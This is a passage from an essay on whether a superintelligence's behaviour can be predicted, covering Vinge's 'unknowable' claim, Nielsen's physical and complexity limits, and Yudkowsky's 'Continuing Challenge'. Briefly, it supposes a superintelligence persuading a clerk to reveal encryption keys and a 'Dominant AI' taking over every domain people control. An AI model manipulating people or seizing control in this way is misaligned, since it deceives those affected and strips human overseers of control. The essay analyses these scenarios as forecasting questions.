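Sullivan's more general argument began as a reply to Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for "Powers", superhuman beings whose thoughts people could not comprehend. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing had described a machine that could do the work of any other computing machine if given a description of that machine and enough memory. A person with pencil and paper can follow the same kind of instructions. If people are universal in this sense, and a superhuman mind is a computation, then people can in principle work through anything it can. Sullivan compared the remaining gap to the one between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes, about four thousand times as much. He thought a difference in kind would be like the one between a wristwatch and any computer, and he considered it a matter of faith that anything exceeds us in that way.

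Sullivan also answered the objection that some things might simply be obvious to a superior mind. People may find the number line obvious because a group of neurons is arranged like one, and dogs probably have something similar. But people have gone on to infinite numbers, while a dog can't get beyond the numbers its brain supplies. A being born with our most advanced theorems wired in would start further along and could explore further, but a broad-minded human with enough time and interest might follow it. Sullivan's thesis was that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings share the same area of comprehensibility, though he admitted that he might never find out if he was wrong.

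The phrase "with enough time" leaves out most of the difficulty. If a machine mind took a trillion elementary steps in one second, a person who carried out one step every second, without sleeping, would need almost 32,000 years to work through them, and might understand nothing at the end. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that someone who knew no Chinese could answer Chinese questions by following a program by hand and still not know what any of the questions meant. This is a problem for Sullivan even if Searle's conclusions about computers are wrong. A person can carry out the steps of a thought without seeing why they lead where they do. To see that, people usually need a shorter version with a few main ideas that they can keep in mind together. Turing's result doesn't imply that every thought has such a version.

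Sullivan conceded that there might be ideas whose parts we lack the memory to hold, but he declined to call this a difference in kind. Whether he was right may not matter much. In *why do people think humans are stupid*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, DragonGod asked whether an AI could have a thought that no human could understand, even in a billion years. One participant replied that he had no idea and couldn't think of any practical purpose for which the answer was important. He drew his intuitions from differences between humans, such as the one between a medieval lord and someone who can make gunpowder. The lord could presumably learn the recipe in an afternoon, but that would help him little if he first encountered gunpowder when it was used against him.

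### Proofs that nobody can read

Mathematics allows a fairly clean test of how far understanding can fall behind, because people can establish that a proof is correct without following it. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle whether one can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. A teenager can understand that statement, but the proof, which another program checked, takes up about 200 terabytes. At a thousand characters a minute, someone would need roughly 380,000 years to read it.

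The computer produced that proof without a superior mind, by splitting the problem into a huge number of cases and going through them. Sullivan argues that a person could do this sort of work in principle. The example supports him, but it also suggests that the principle may matter little in practice. It shows, too, that people can know precisely what a theorem establishes and rely on it, even when the only proof they have is too long for anyone to take in.

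A more capable machine might write many proofs that look like those of mathematicians. Suppose it produced 700 manuscripts at once, some with a proof in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. The others could contain errors, so each would be only a claim until mathematicians had checked it.

A Lean proof establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Someone still has to check that this statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, which requires understanding the theorem but not the proof. A mathematician who spent a week on each of the 700 manuscripts would need more than thirteen years. Hanson's argument about groups works well here, because 700 mathematicians with the right training could finish in a week. The number of manuscripts is a matter of speed, and so of weak superhumanity.

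Evidence for Vinge's stronger claim would be a proof that the checker had accepted but that mathematicians could not break into ideas they could teach to students, even after years of study with the machine answering their questions. One such failure might only mean that nobody had been clever enough yet, since mathematicians often find simpler proofs of old theorems. But if such failures became common among the most important results, while the machines kept building new work on those results, it would be hard to maintain that humans just needed more time.

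### What insects get right

In the post that opens the collection from Finney and colleagues, Hal Finney questioned the animal analogy. He argued that insects' failure to understand humans proves little, because insects probably understand nothing at all. For a fairer comparison, he considered whether their instincts, which amount to a model of the world, work on people. A butterfly's instincts get it to flowers and away from predators, and they mostly work on people too, because butterflies avoid large animals, including humans who might carry nets. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have done even better, living off humans for ages without any notion of what a human is. Finney inferred that we could likewise draw simple conclusions about posthumans in our own terms, even though their mental life would remain far beyond us.

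This seems right as far as it goes, and it doesn't depend on humans being universal computers or good at abstraction. But the butterfly's model leaves out some serious dangers. Fleeing large animals saves it from a child with a net but not from a farmer who ploughs up the meadow, and ploughing can kill far more butterflies than children do. An insect's instincts track only some of the human behaviour that determines whether it survives. Cockroaches may have better instincts for surviving humans, but natural selection produced those instincts by killing the cockroaches whose instincts were worse. People facing a superhuman mind would want a model that worked before its mistakes had killed a large number of them.

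### What Vinge conceded

In his reply to the 1998 comments, Vinge noted that the commenters mostly attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas he was used to people doubting that machines would ever match humans. He took Hanson's main point to be that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in some general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge wrote that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition and some points supporting it. He admitted that several of these points rested on assumptions about what superhumanity would be like, particularly analogies with distributed computer systems.

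He said that the intuition still made him support the strong version of the claim, but that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view, close to Hanson's, increasingly plausible. He described a creature much like a person with extraordinarily good hunches. Most of its thinking would be unconscious, as most of ours is, but on an enormously larger scale. The part that made the final decisions might be no deeper than a human being. We could imagine such a creature fairly well, since we too act on conclusions without knowing how we reached them.

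Vinge then retreated to a "mild form" of his claim. He still thought it very credible that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He also told Sullivan that he did not expect superhumans to work out first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers. When Hanson asked him to rebuke the fans who refused to think beyond the singularity, Vinge answered that he enjoyed speculating about what lay beyond it, and that doing so was a matter of life and death if the transition was slow.

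Vinge included with his reply a scenario from 1996, which he offered as one possible form of unknowability. It describes a worldwide network of billions of reasoning nodes, many of them superhuman, which merge to solve a hard problem and then break up into smaller minds. Vinge compares the nodes to bacteria, which pass genes between very different types, so that even the losers of a contest contribute to later solutions. He also compares them to business corporations, which can change size and whose knowledge often outlives them. Vinge describes the later world as beyond human knowing, yet he makes a fair amount of it intelligible in a few paragraphs. This is some evidence for Hanson's view about the general nature of such minds. Readers can understand in outline how these beings might compete, though not how it would feel to lack a lasting self.

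Some of the people trying to understand superhuman minds might also become more than human. Sullivan complained that the singularity looks bewildering only if you picture yourself standing still while others advance. In a later post to Finney and colleagues, Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would see a horizon that moved ahead of them, and might cope easily with the changes. But he doubted that they would be the same person in any ordinary sense. A child in some way contains the embryo it grew from, yet "enhanced" hardly describes what happened to the embryo. An enhanced human who understood posthumans would therefore show that somebody could understand them, but not that we could.

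Hanson was "mostly satisfied" by Vinge's reply. In a post of 7 September 1998, he wrote that Vinge evidently did not mean "unknowable" literally, although for some reason he still liked the word, and that it was hard to object much to the milder wording. They now disagreed about timing. Hanson supposed that most thoughtful people would accept that descendants who kept improving their technology for a billion years might become very difficult for us to envision. But Vinge expected superhuman machines within a few decades and a comparable transformation within a few years after that, and Hanson wanted an argument for this timing. On 16 September, Vinge restated the milder claim and left the form of the later world entirely open. Hanson replied the same day with "O.K. Uncle". He had tried to organize a debate about a specific theory, and it now seemed to him that Vinge meant little more by "singularity"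 than that superhumans would bring big changes.

The milder claim is vague, but the Mark Twain example suggests we could make it definite by asking how long an intelligent outsider would need to learn what is going on. Twain would need a day or two. If each central idea of a superhuman world took a bright adult ten years to master, a person could learn about five of them in a working life. Hanson and Sullivan would then be right that every one of those ideas was within human reach, but Vinge would also be right that hardly anyone could follow what was happening.

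## What do the laws of physics and mathematics rule out?

Even without understanding a superhuman mind or knowing what it wants, people can predict that it will not send messages faster than light. This was Nielsen's main argument against the wall in 1998. The laws of nature apply to every physical object, including machines that nobody has designed yet, so people can identify limits on future technologies without knowing what those technologies are. Sandberg (1999) wrote in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that physics likewise constrains intelligent beings, whatever their motives, culture or technology.

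Nielsen defined a "Dominant AI" as one that takes over every area in which people care about being in charge. He argued against two views. The first, which he called the *Incomprehensibility Hypothesis*, is that if such an AI arises, nobody can make predictions beyond that point. The second, which he called the *Defeatist Hypothesis*, is that new technology will make possible whatever physical law allows, so there is no point in trying to predict anything. He doubted that a Dominant AI would arise, but he thought both views were far too pessimistic even if one did.

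The Defeatist Hypothesis comes close to refuting itself, because if machines could eventually do everything that physical law allows, anyone who knew the law well enough would know what the machines could do. Nielsen replied that people don't yet know physical law that well. They have a poor idea of where the limits lie or how to build anything that reaches them, but they can make progress on both questions before any superintelligence exists.

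### Limits on machines that nobody has designed

Nielsen began with Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity, in which observers moving relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Suppose Earth could send an instantaneous message to a spaceship ten light-years away that is receding at 60 percent of the speed of light, and the crew replied at once with the same kind of transmitter. What counts as "now" on Earth is earlier for the crew than for people on Earth, by vL/c², where v is the ship's speed, L its distance and c the speed of light. The reply would therefore arrive six years before Earth sent the message. Any faster-than-light signal would allow the same thing with a suitable ship. Nielsen concluded only that such signals are very likely impossible, since nobody has evidence of them and there are other theoretical reasons to reject them.

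He also mentioned the uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both a particle's position and its momentum. The product of the two uncertainties is at least ħ/2, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. An electron confined to the width of an atom has a speed that is uncertain by at least 580 kilometres a second, however good the instruments are.

His next example, the no-cloning theorem, dates from 1982, when two groups of researchers noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. A quantum bit can be in state 0, in state 1 or in a combination a·0 + b·1, which physicists call a superposition. Suppose a machine turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum mechanics is linear, so the machine must act on each part of a superposition separately, and a·0 + b·1 becomes a·00 + b·11. But two copies of the original state would be (a·0 +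 b·1)(a·0 + b·1), which multiplies out to a²·00 + ab·01 + ab·10 + b²·11. The two results agree only if a or b is zero, so the machine can't copy any superposition of 0 and 1.

This proof covers every copying machine anyone will ever build. Nielsen stressed that it uses only elementary facts known in the 1920s. Physicists could have found it at any time in the following half-century. Even a complete theory of physics would leave people with consequences to work out.

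Mathematics also limits what machines can do. Nielsen pointed out that no algorithm can classify topological spaces, which are shapes that count as the same if one can be stretched and bent into the other. In 1958 A. A. Markov proved that in four or more dimensions no algorithm can determine, for every pair of such shapes, whether they are the same. A superintelligence that runs on computers would have the same limit, although it might settle many cases that people can't.

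Nielsen's last example is a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. If you have a network of logic gates and its inputs, you can easily find the output by going through the gates one by one. In the succinct version, the solver gets only a short set of rules for generating the network, which may be exponentially larger than the rules. If the rules label each gate with a 200-bit number, there may be 2²⁰⁰ gates, or about 10⁶⁰. Theorists have proved that no method on an ordinary computer can avoid exponential growth in computing time in all cases. Nielsen wrote that they had proved this for quantum computers too, but that remains unproven, although nearly all specialists expect it to be true.

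Hardly anyone needs to solve Succinct Circuit Value, however. People care more about whether a machine could quickly find the best timetable or the shortest proof of a theorem. For many such problems, a proposed solution is easy to check. The open question of P versus NP is whether solutions that are easy to check must also be easy to find. Nielsen acknowledged that computer scientists had answered almost none of the important questions of this type. Even if they prove that P and NP differ, a machine could still find timetables nearly as good as the best one.

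### How high the ceilings are

Some physical limits apply to any thinking machine, because it has to use energy, store information and send signals between its parts.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit of information always produces heat. Before the erasure the memory could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Its entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much. At temperature T, this means releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat.

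In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed of a computer with a mass of one kilogram. He used a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which implies that a system with energy E needs at least a time h/4E to change from one state into a clearly different one, where h is Planck's constant. Lloyd set E equal to mc², the energy of the computer's whole mass. A machine that reached his limit would resemble a contained nuclear explosion, with a temperature of about a billion degrees.

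Jacob Bekenstein had already found in 1981 that the information a region of space can hold is limited by its radius and energy. If a small region could hold unlimited information, someone could reduce the total entropy of the universe by dropping it into a black hole. Sandberg (1997) told the Extropians list that this bound makes it fairly obvious that technology can't have a vertical asymptote, meaning a date at which it becomes infinite.

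| Limit | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to erase one bit (Landauer) | kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, about room temperature |
| Speed of computing (Lloyd) | 4mc²/h | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for one kilogram |
| Information in a sphere (Bekenstein) | 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | 2.6 × 10⁴² bits for one kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres |
| Delay of a signal | distance/c | 67 milliseconds for 20,000 kilometres, halfway round the Earth |

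A delay of 67 milliseconds would seem like about eighteen and a half hours to a machine that thought a million times faster than a person. Parts of such a machine on opposite sides of the planet would have to work rather like people who exchange letters. Vinge imagined minds that merge across a worldwide network, and we can already say that the faster such minds think, the less closely their distant parts can think together.

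Growth that multiplies each year reaches even very high limits quickly, so the other limits matter, though people sometimes object that they are so high they might as well be infinite. The objection would hold if technology grew by a fixed amount each year. Suppose the largest *training run*, the computation that produces an AI model, takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations and grows fivefold a year, roughly as the largest runs did in the mid-2020s. Suppose also that each operation erases 1,000 bits, and that the computers work at Landauer's limit at room temperature and get all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

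The planet's sunlight supplies 5.4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, enough for 1.9 × 10⁴⁵ erasures, or 1.9 × 10⁴² operations at 1,000 erasures each. That is 3.7 × 10¹⁵ times as many operations as in the original run. If training runs grew fivefold each year, a single run would use a full year of the planet's sunlight after about 22 years.

Changing the assumptions moves the date only modestly. If each operation erased a million bits, the date would come about four years earlier. Capturing the entire output of the Sun, more than two billion times as much power, would delay it by only 13 years. Slower growth makes a larger difference, because a run that only doubled every year would take about 52 years to reach the ceiling. These dates show that a fivefold yearly increase can't last for even one human working life on this route. In practice, growth would stop well before these dates, because builders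 would run short of chips, power stations and money, and giving all the sunlight to computers would kill the plants.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and in 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can in principle do without erasure. The computer keeps a record of its steps, copies out the answer and then runs the steps backwards to clear its memory. This method, called *reversible computing*, could use far less energy per operation, though it would generally be slower and need more memory, and nobody has made it practical on a large scale.

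Lloyd's limit would still apply. If each operation took 1,000 of Lloyd's elementary steps and the trend continued, in about 41 years a training run would take his one-kilogram computer a year to complete. Turning the whole mass of the Earth into such computers would allow another 35 years of growth. After that, computing would have to spread into space, where the volume reachable from Earth grows at most with the cube of the time. A thousand years into that expansion, the maximum volume would be growing by 0.3 percent a year.

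These figures count operations, but a better program can get the same result from fewer of them. The research group Forethought combines hardware and software progress into one measure, *effective compute*. Its paper *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips could improve about a hundredfold with current methods and about a millionfold if they approach Landauer's limit. It estimates that software could improve by a factor of about ten trillion, possibly more. The software estimate is much less certain because it doesn't follow from any physical law. If it is even roughly right, though, software has more room to improve than hardware, whose limits are easier to calculate.

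These limits also leave room for superintelligence. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the sunlight reaching Earth could power the equivalent of a million brains for each person alive, even if machines never became more efficient than brains. Bostrom's claim of verticality can't hold forever under these limits, but a limited surge would be enough for what Vinge had in mind.

### Yudkowsky's Continuing Challenge

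A year before Hanson's debate, members of the Extropians list argued about whether anyone could put limits of this kind on superhuman minds. In *Constraints on the "singularity"*, Ramez Naam (1997) thought it somewhat disingenuous to speak of a singularity when the best models of the world showed bounded, or at most exponential, growth. He suggested that Planck's constant limits how finely anyone can build, and that the speed of light limits how fast a superhuman power can expand and how fast signals can cross its brain. He also suspected that assembling complex objects atom by atom would be too chaotic to plan without trial and error. He admitted that future physics might remove these constraints, and asked where growth would level off if they remained.

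Naam then proposed calculating how much computing power fits into a given volume before the matter collapses into a black hole, how much the whole universe could supply, and how long a power from Earth would need to spread through the galaxy. He thought the view ahead was an "event fog", which gets dimmer with distance, rather than an event horizon.

Yudkowsky (1997), then eighteen, replied that a superintelligence would soon be so far beyond our ability to predict that it didn't matter how gradually that ability declined. He announced a "Continuing Challenge", under which anyone who wanted to place a physical limit on the Powers would have to place it on him first. He then tried to refute each of Naam's bounds.

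He answered the question about volume by saying that negative matter would let a computer contain any amount of material with a net mass of zero. Sandberg (1997) objected that if matter with negative energy existed, empty space would decay by producing it. Sandberg allowed an exception for the Casimir effect, in which the gap between two very close metal plates has slightly less energy than empty space. Yudkowsky (1997) replied, "One flaw, no law", and proposed to do the computing between the plates.

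This doesn't work. If ideal plates are ten nanometres apart, the energy in the gap is about 4 × 10⁻⁴ joules per square metre below that of empty space. Even two plates of carbon one atom thick have a mass equivalent to about 10¹¹ joules per square metre, more than a hundred trillion times as much. The plates and gap together therefore have positive mass, and a computer in the gap would add more. Sandberg had also cited the energy conditions of general relativity. This argument was weaker, because the conditions are assumptions about matter and the Casimir effect violates them. But in 2008 Horacio Casini derived a version of Bekenstein's bound from quantum field theory without assuming those conditions.

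Yudkowsky argued that the universe has infinite computing power because physical processes use real numbers, which have infinitely many digits. A machine that could store such numbers exactly would be more powerful than any ordinary computer. But if someone tried to store a number in the length of a one-metre metal rod, each further binary digit would halve the distance they had to measure. By about the 33rd digit that distance is the width of an atom, and by the 116th it is below the Planck length, where current physics gives no clear meaning to distance. Bekenstein's bound rules out every other way of storing infinitely many digits in a finite space with finite energy. Naam (1997) gave essentially this reply at the time. He thought that anyone who tried to exploit real numbers would run into the Planck scale and end up with quantum computing, which is extremely powerful for some problems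 but not infinitely so.

Yudkowsky also recalled reading, in a book by Roger Penrose, about physical processes that no computer could simulate, though he couldn't remember the details. He was probably thinking of a 1981 result by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who showed that a wave can start in a computable state and develop into one that no computer can calculate. But the starting shape has to be unrealistically rough, and in 2002 Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed that the effect disappears under a more physical account of what it means to measure a wave.

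Yudkowsky's best argument was about the speed of light. He first claimed that general relativity makes it "fundamentally arbitrary", and Sandberg corrected him, since light has the same speed in every local region. Yudkowsky then pointed to *Tipler cylinders*, massive rotating cylinders around which, according to Einstein's equations, a traveller could return to their own past. This requires no new laws, and physicists still have no quantum theory of gravity that would settle whether such things can exist. But a solution of the equations describes a possible universe, and it doesn't follow that anyone could build such a thing in ours. The cylinder in Frank Tipler's 1974 solution is infinitely long, and in 1992 Stephen Hawking showed that nobody could create a time machine in a finite region without negative energy.

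Even a time machine wouldn't produce the infinitely fast computers that Yudkowsky expected. In 2008 Scott Aaronson and John Watrous studied a computer that can send data into its own past, using a standard model of how quantum physics would prevent paradoxes. They found that it could quickly solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Succinct Circuit Value is probably not one of these problems.

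Another of his loopholes had already failed by then. He listed the seemingly instantaneous effect of a quantum measurement on a distant particle as a possible way round the speed of light. In the early 1980s Nick Herbert had proposed sending signals this way, by making many copies of one particle from a linked pair and using them to detect what someone had done to the other particle. Attempts to find the mistake in Herbert's proposal led to the no-cloning theorem.

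In his second post, Yudkowsky put the challenge more carefully. He asked for one practical limit that is mathematically unbreakable under the known laws of physics, and he argued that because past limits had failed, anyone who proposed a new one had the burden of proof. The no-cloning theorem is a good answer within quantum mechanics. But his demand is too strict for a dispute about prediction. On Nielsen's definition, a forecaster only needs a reason to give some futures better odds than others, and can therefore give a loophole that requires an infinitely long cylinder worse odds than the limit it would break.

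Naam complained that Yudkowsky had made a straw man of him, since Naam had said from the start that a future being might see past these limits. He wanted people to use their limited intellects to learn something about the future, and said it was like sticking one's head in the sand to reply that some smarter being would figure everything out. Sandberg (1997) also considered appeals to the abilities of unknowable beings a poor way to make projections.

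Yudkowsky also asked how people who can hardly predict other cultures could predict a transhuman. Intuitively, it seemed to him as impossible as an abacus simulating a PowerPC 604, a computer chip of the time. The comparison works for predicting what the chip will calculate, but someone with an abacus can work out a limit on the chip's speed without simulating it. The 604 could start at most four instructions on each tick of its clock, so at 100 million ticks a second it could never exceed 400 million instructions a second.

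Yudkowsky no longer defends these posts. On his personal website, he asks readers to regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, whose opinions he does not share. That includes the Challenge, although the error he discusses in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* is his early view of morality, not his physics. In his recent work, he treats the limits as real but distant. He published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website, says that physical law permits minds that think at least tens of thousands of times faster than people and can copy themselves. An argument for danger along those lines requires only that machines pass human limits, and physics gives no reason to think they can't.

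### How calculated limits fail

Yudkowsky was right that scientists have sometimes announced limits that turned out to be wrong. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun could not have shone for much more than tens of millions of years. It is about 4.6 billion years old. Kelvin's arithmetic was correct for a body that shines by slowly contracting, and the law of energy conservation he relied on still holds, but his list of possible energy sources left out nuclear fusion, which was unknown at the time. He said himself that his conclusion would fail if there were sources nobody knew about.

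*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a deadlier mistake of the same sort. In 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. They had assumed that only one of the bomb's two kinds of lithium, lithium-6, would contribute, but the other, lithium-7, turned into tritium, a fusion fuel, far faster than they expected. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation.

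In 1946, physicists correctly concluded that a thermonuclear explosion could not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. They calculated that heated air would lose energy by radiation faster than nuclear reactions could supply it. They only had to compare the most energy the reactions could add with the least the air would lose, so they didn't need an exact account of everything that would happen in the fireball. The Castle Bravo forecast, by contrast, was a best estimate, and it failed because it left out one process.

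Some physical limits deserve more trust than others. The no-cloning theorem rests on one general feature of quantum mechanics, which physicists have tested in many experiments, while Naam's doubts about atomic assembly depend on what engineers know how to do. A superintelligence would be much more likely to find an overlooked process than to overturn a principle that every known process obeys. New theories also tend to keep the successful predictions of old ones. Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity in 1915, but Newton's equations are still accurate enough to land a spacecraft on the Moon.

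### Showing what could be built

The engineer K. Eric Drexler instead used physical law to show what future technology could do. In what he calls *exploratory engineering*, a designer describes a machine that nobody can yet build and uses known science to work out whether it would function. The designer leaves large margins for error and doesn't try to find the best design or predict which one people will choose. If even a clumsy version would work, a more advanced technology should be able to do at least as well.

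Space travel is a good example of how this can succeed. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the change in speed that a rocket can achieve:

Δv = u ln(m₀/m₁),

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to air and gravity, and burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4. The loaded rocket must therefore weigh about eight and a half times as much as the empty one. That is difficult but not absurd, and one could do the sum 23 years before anyone flew a rocket with liquid fuel. It didn't reveal when people would go into space, who would go first or why.

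Drexler applied the method to machines made of precisely placed atoms. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he estimated that such a mechanical computer could execute about 10¹⁶ instructions per joule. AI chips of the mid-2020s perform a few times 10¹² operations per joule, and Landauer's limit allows about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ if each operation erases 1,000 bits. The comparison is approximate because instructions and operations aren't quite the same thing. A forecaster can expect mature technology to fall between the performance of a workable design, which the best machine should at least match, and the physical limit, which no machine can exceed.

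This works only if the design is sound. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued for several years that machines could not pick up and place atoms in the way Drexler needed, because the tools would be too bulky and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that his designs didn't use tools of that sort. More than thirty years after *Nanosystems*, nobody has built the machines. This doesn't show that they are impossible, but the estimate remains untested.

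Physical law may even reveal something about what advanced machines will look like. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* suggests that because a superintelligence very likely won't overturn known laws, inventions it optimizes within those laws may look familiar. Sharks and dolphins, for example, evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors because both have to move quickly through water. But this helps only if the forecaster knows what the machine is for, since someone who knew all of fluid dynamics could predict the shape of a fast submarine but not whether anyone would want one.

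### Dangers that the laws permit

No amount of intelligence is enough to work out a message from the encrypted text alone if it was encrypted with a *one-time pad*, a random secret key that is as long as the message and never used again. For every possible message of that length, exactly one key would have produced the same encrypted text. All the keys are equally likely, so the text reveals nothing about the message except its length, as Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s. But no theorem rules out a superintelligence persuading the clerk who keeps the keys to reveal them, or watching the recipient read the message.

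Nielsen made a similar concession in 1998, when he called the constraints he had described "arguably not so interesting" and said he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how institutions would evolve. Physical limits are of little help with that question because institutions rarely operate near them. Two governments can use the same amount of energy and treat their citizens in opposite ways.

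In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) still holds that superintelligent systems would be constrained by physics, chemistry, biology, economics and computational complexity. But he now worries most about what these constraints allow, which is a harder problem for the argument from limits. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity. Bostrom calls the view that such a thing exists the *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Nielsen treats it as a claim about the universe rather than about AI, since any such recipe is either possible or impossible whether or not anyone looks for it, and a superintelligence might do no more than find it sooner.

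Physicists can reject every perpetual-motion machine at once because all of them would break the same law, but no comparable law forbids a cheap weapon. To show that no recipes for ruin exist, someone would have to rule out an enormous number of possible technologies with little in common, while a single working example would prove that one does. So the general laws that make Nielsen's 1998 argument powerful give very little reassurance about recipes for ruin.

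People can still discover particular dangers in advance. Nielsen gives the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life. Some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognize them and that they could spread unchecked. Many of the researchers who had been working towards such organisms gave up the work and together published a warning in the journal *Science*. They used known biology to make an uncertain but useful prediction about something nobody had built, much as Drexler used known physics.

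With dangerous technologies, though, exploratory engineering carries a risk that it doesn't carry with rockets, because a design detailed enough to convince sceptics may also help someone build the technology. For this reason, Nielsen left a section on specific viruses out of the published version of his 2026 talk, although all its material was already public. He observed that critics can dismiss a warning as vague if it omits the details and call it irresponsible if it includes them. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to judge how much the specialists know.

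Near the end of his 2025 essay, Nielsen approvingly quotes Vinge's "opaque wall across the future". He says that detailed physical models can plausibly predict the climate, but that a superintelligence might act in some decisive way that nobody can predict, because it is by definition far more intelligent than people. This sounds like the Incomprehensibility Hypothesis he rejected in 1998, but his earlier argument still holds if he means only that people can't predict the act itself. They could know, for example, that it would not involve faster-than-light signals.

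Nielsen has also moved further from the Defeatist Hypothesis. In 1998 he supposed, for the sake of argument, that everything the laws of physics allow will become possible. In 2026 he wrote that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, however long and hard anyone looks, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially. Ordinary proteins, for example, are made from 20 kinds of building block, so a chain of 100 has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰. A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at Lloyd's limit for the present age of the universe, would complete about 10⁹³ operations, so even a superintelligence would have to leave nearly all of those proteins unexamined. Nielsen thinks the technologies people do find depend on their ideas and institutions, which he had been unsure anyone could forecast.

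## Can we predict what a superintelligence would do within those limits?

In his 1998 comment, Bostrom made three forecasts about the world after superintelligence. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if several independent superintelligences competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. He also proposed the *track hypothesis*, which says that the values of the people who build the first superintelligence determine the state the world ends up in. Physics allows these outcomes without requiring them, so the forecasts have to rest on motives or competition.

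Mitchell Porter made fun of the whole exercise in a 1998 post kept by Finney and colleagues. He claimed to have discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. His result was that a superintelligence would not grow in all directions at just below light speed. Someone who believes in strong unpredictability would also recommend flipping a coin, so Bostrom's forecasts are worth having only if his reasoning predicts better than chance.

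### Would it spread through space?

Vinge tried to explain the Fermi paradox by suggesting that other civilizations have become too weird to interact with. The paradox is that the universe seems to have had plenty of time and room for other civilizations, yet astronomers find no sign of any. Bostrom used the expansion forecast to argue that strangeness alone doesn't explain this. A civilization that takes the energy of one star after another changes how those stars look from a distance, however strange its thinking is.

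In their 2013 paper *Eternity in six hours*, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg worked out how hard such an expansion would be. They imagined a civilization that takes Mercury apart over about three decades, turns it into solar collectors around the Sun, and uses the energy to launch self-copying probes directly at other galaxies. The universe is expanding, so most galaxies are permanently out of reach, but probes at half the speed of light could still reach about 116 million of them, and probes at 99 percent could reach about four billion. The launches would use roughly six hours of the Sun's output, which is where the title comes from. Divided among 116 million galaxies, that energy could accelerate about 5,000 tonnes per galaxy to half the speed of light, if none were wasted.

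Armstrong and Sandberg concluded that civilizations in millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now, which makes the silence harder to explain. Vinge's explanation also has to hold for every civilization, because even a few that expanded as Bostrom forecast would leave visible traces. Suppose there have been a thousand superintelligent civilizations near enough to reach us, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of expanding. The chance that none of them expanded would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000.

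The argument is weakest in assuming that the civilizations are independent. If superintelligence always discovers the same reason to stay at home, then a thousand civilizations are no better evidence than one. Vinge's suggestion, read generously, is of this kind. So a belief that advanced minds converge can support a forecast of either silence or expansion, depending on what they converge on.

The absence of any sign of alien civilizations could count against Bostrom only if such civilizations exist. In 2018 Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord pointed out that estimates of the number of civilizations multiply several factors, some known only to within many orders of magnitude. When they carried that uncertainty through the calculation, they found a substantial probability that we are alone in the observable universe. If we are, the silence is not evidence about what superintelligences do.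 Vinge conceded in his reply to the 1998 comments that intelligence destroying itself would explain the Fermi paradox better than the singularity would.

Even if we knew what a superintelligence wanted, we might not be able to predict what it would do. In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested that a civilization that wanted as much computation as possible might go quiet for a very long time, because erasing a bit takes less energy when the universe is colder. Two years later, Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel replied that such a civilization would gain nothing by waiting, since it could already dump its waste entropy into the matter around it. If they are right, the argument for waiting was a mistake. But careful people who assumed the same goal and the same basic laws still disagreed about what those laws implied, and so reached opposite conclusions about what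 a civilization would visibly do.

### Economics without people

Bostrom's second forecast conflicted with a comment by Yudkowsky in the same collection. Yudkowsky wrote that human defaults rest on evolution, on physics at everyday scales and on game theory between mortals, and that none of these would survive. Superior force would override whatever evolution had dictated. On game theory, he asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources, or even more than one distinguishable agent. "Our world is too deeply grounded in stupidity to survive superintelligence," he wrote. As a test, he proposed that anyone who wants to argue about life after the singularity must be able to program the argument into an AI that starts as a blank slate, with no human assumptions.

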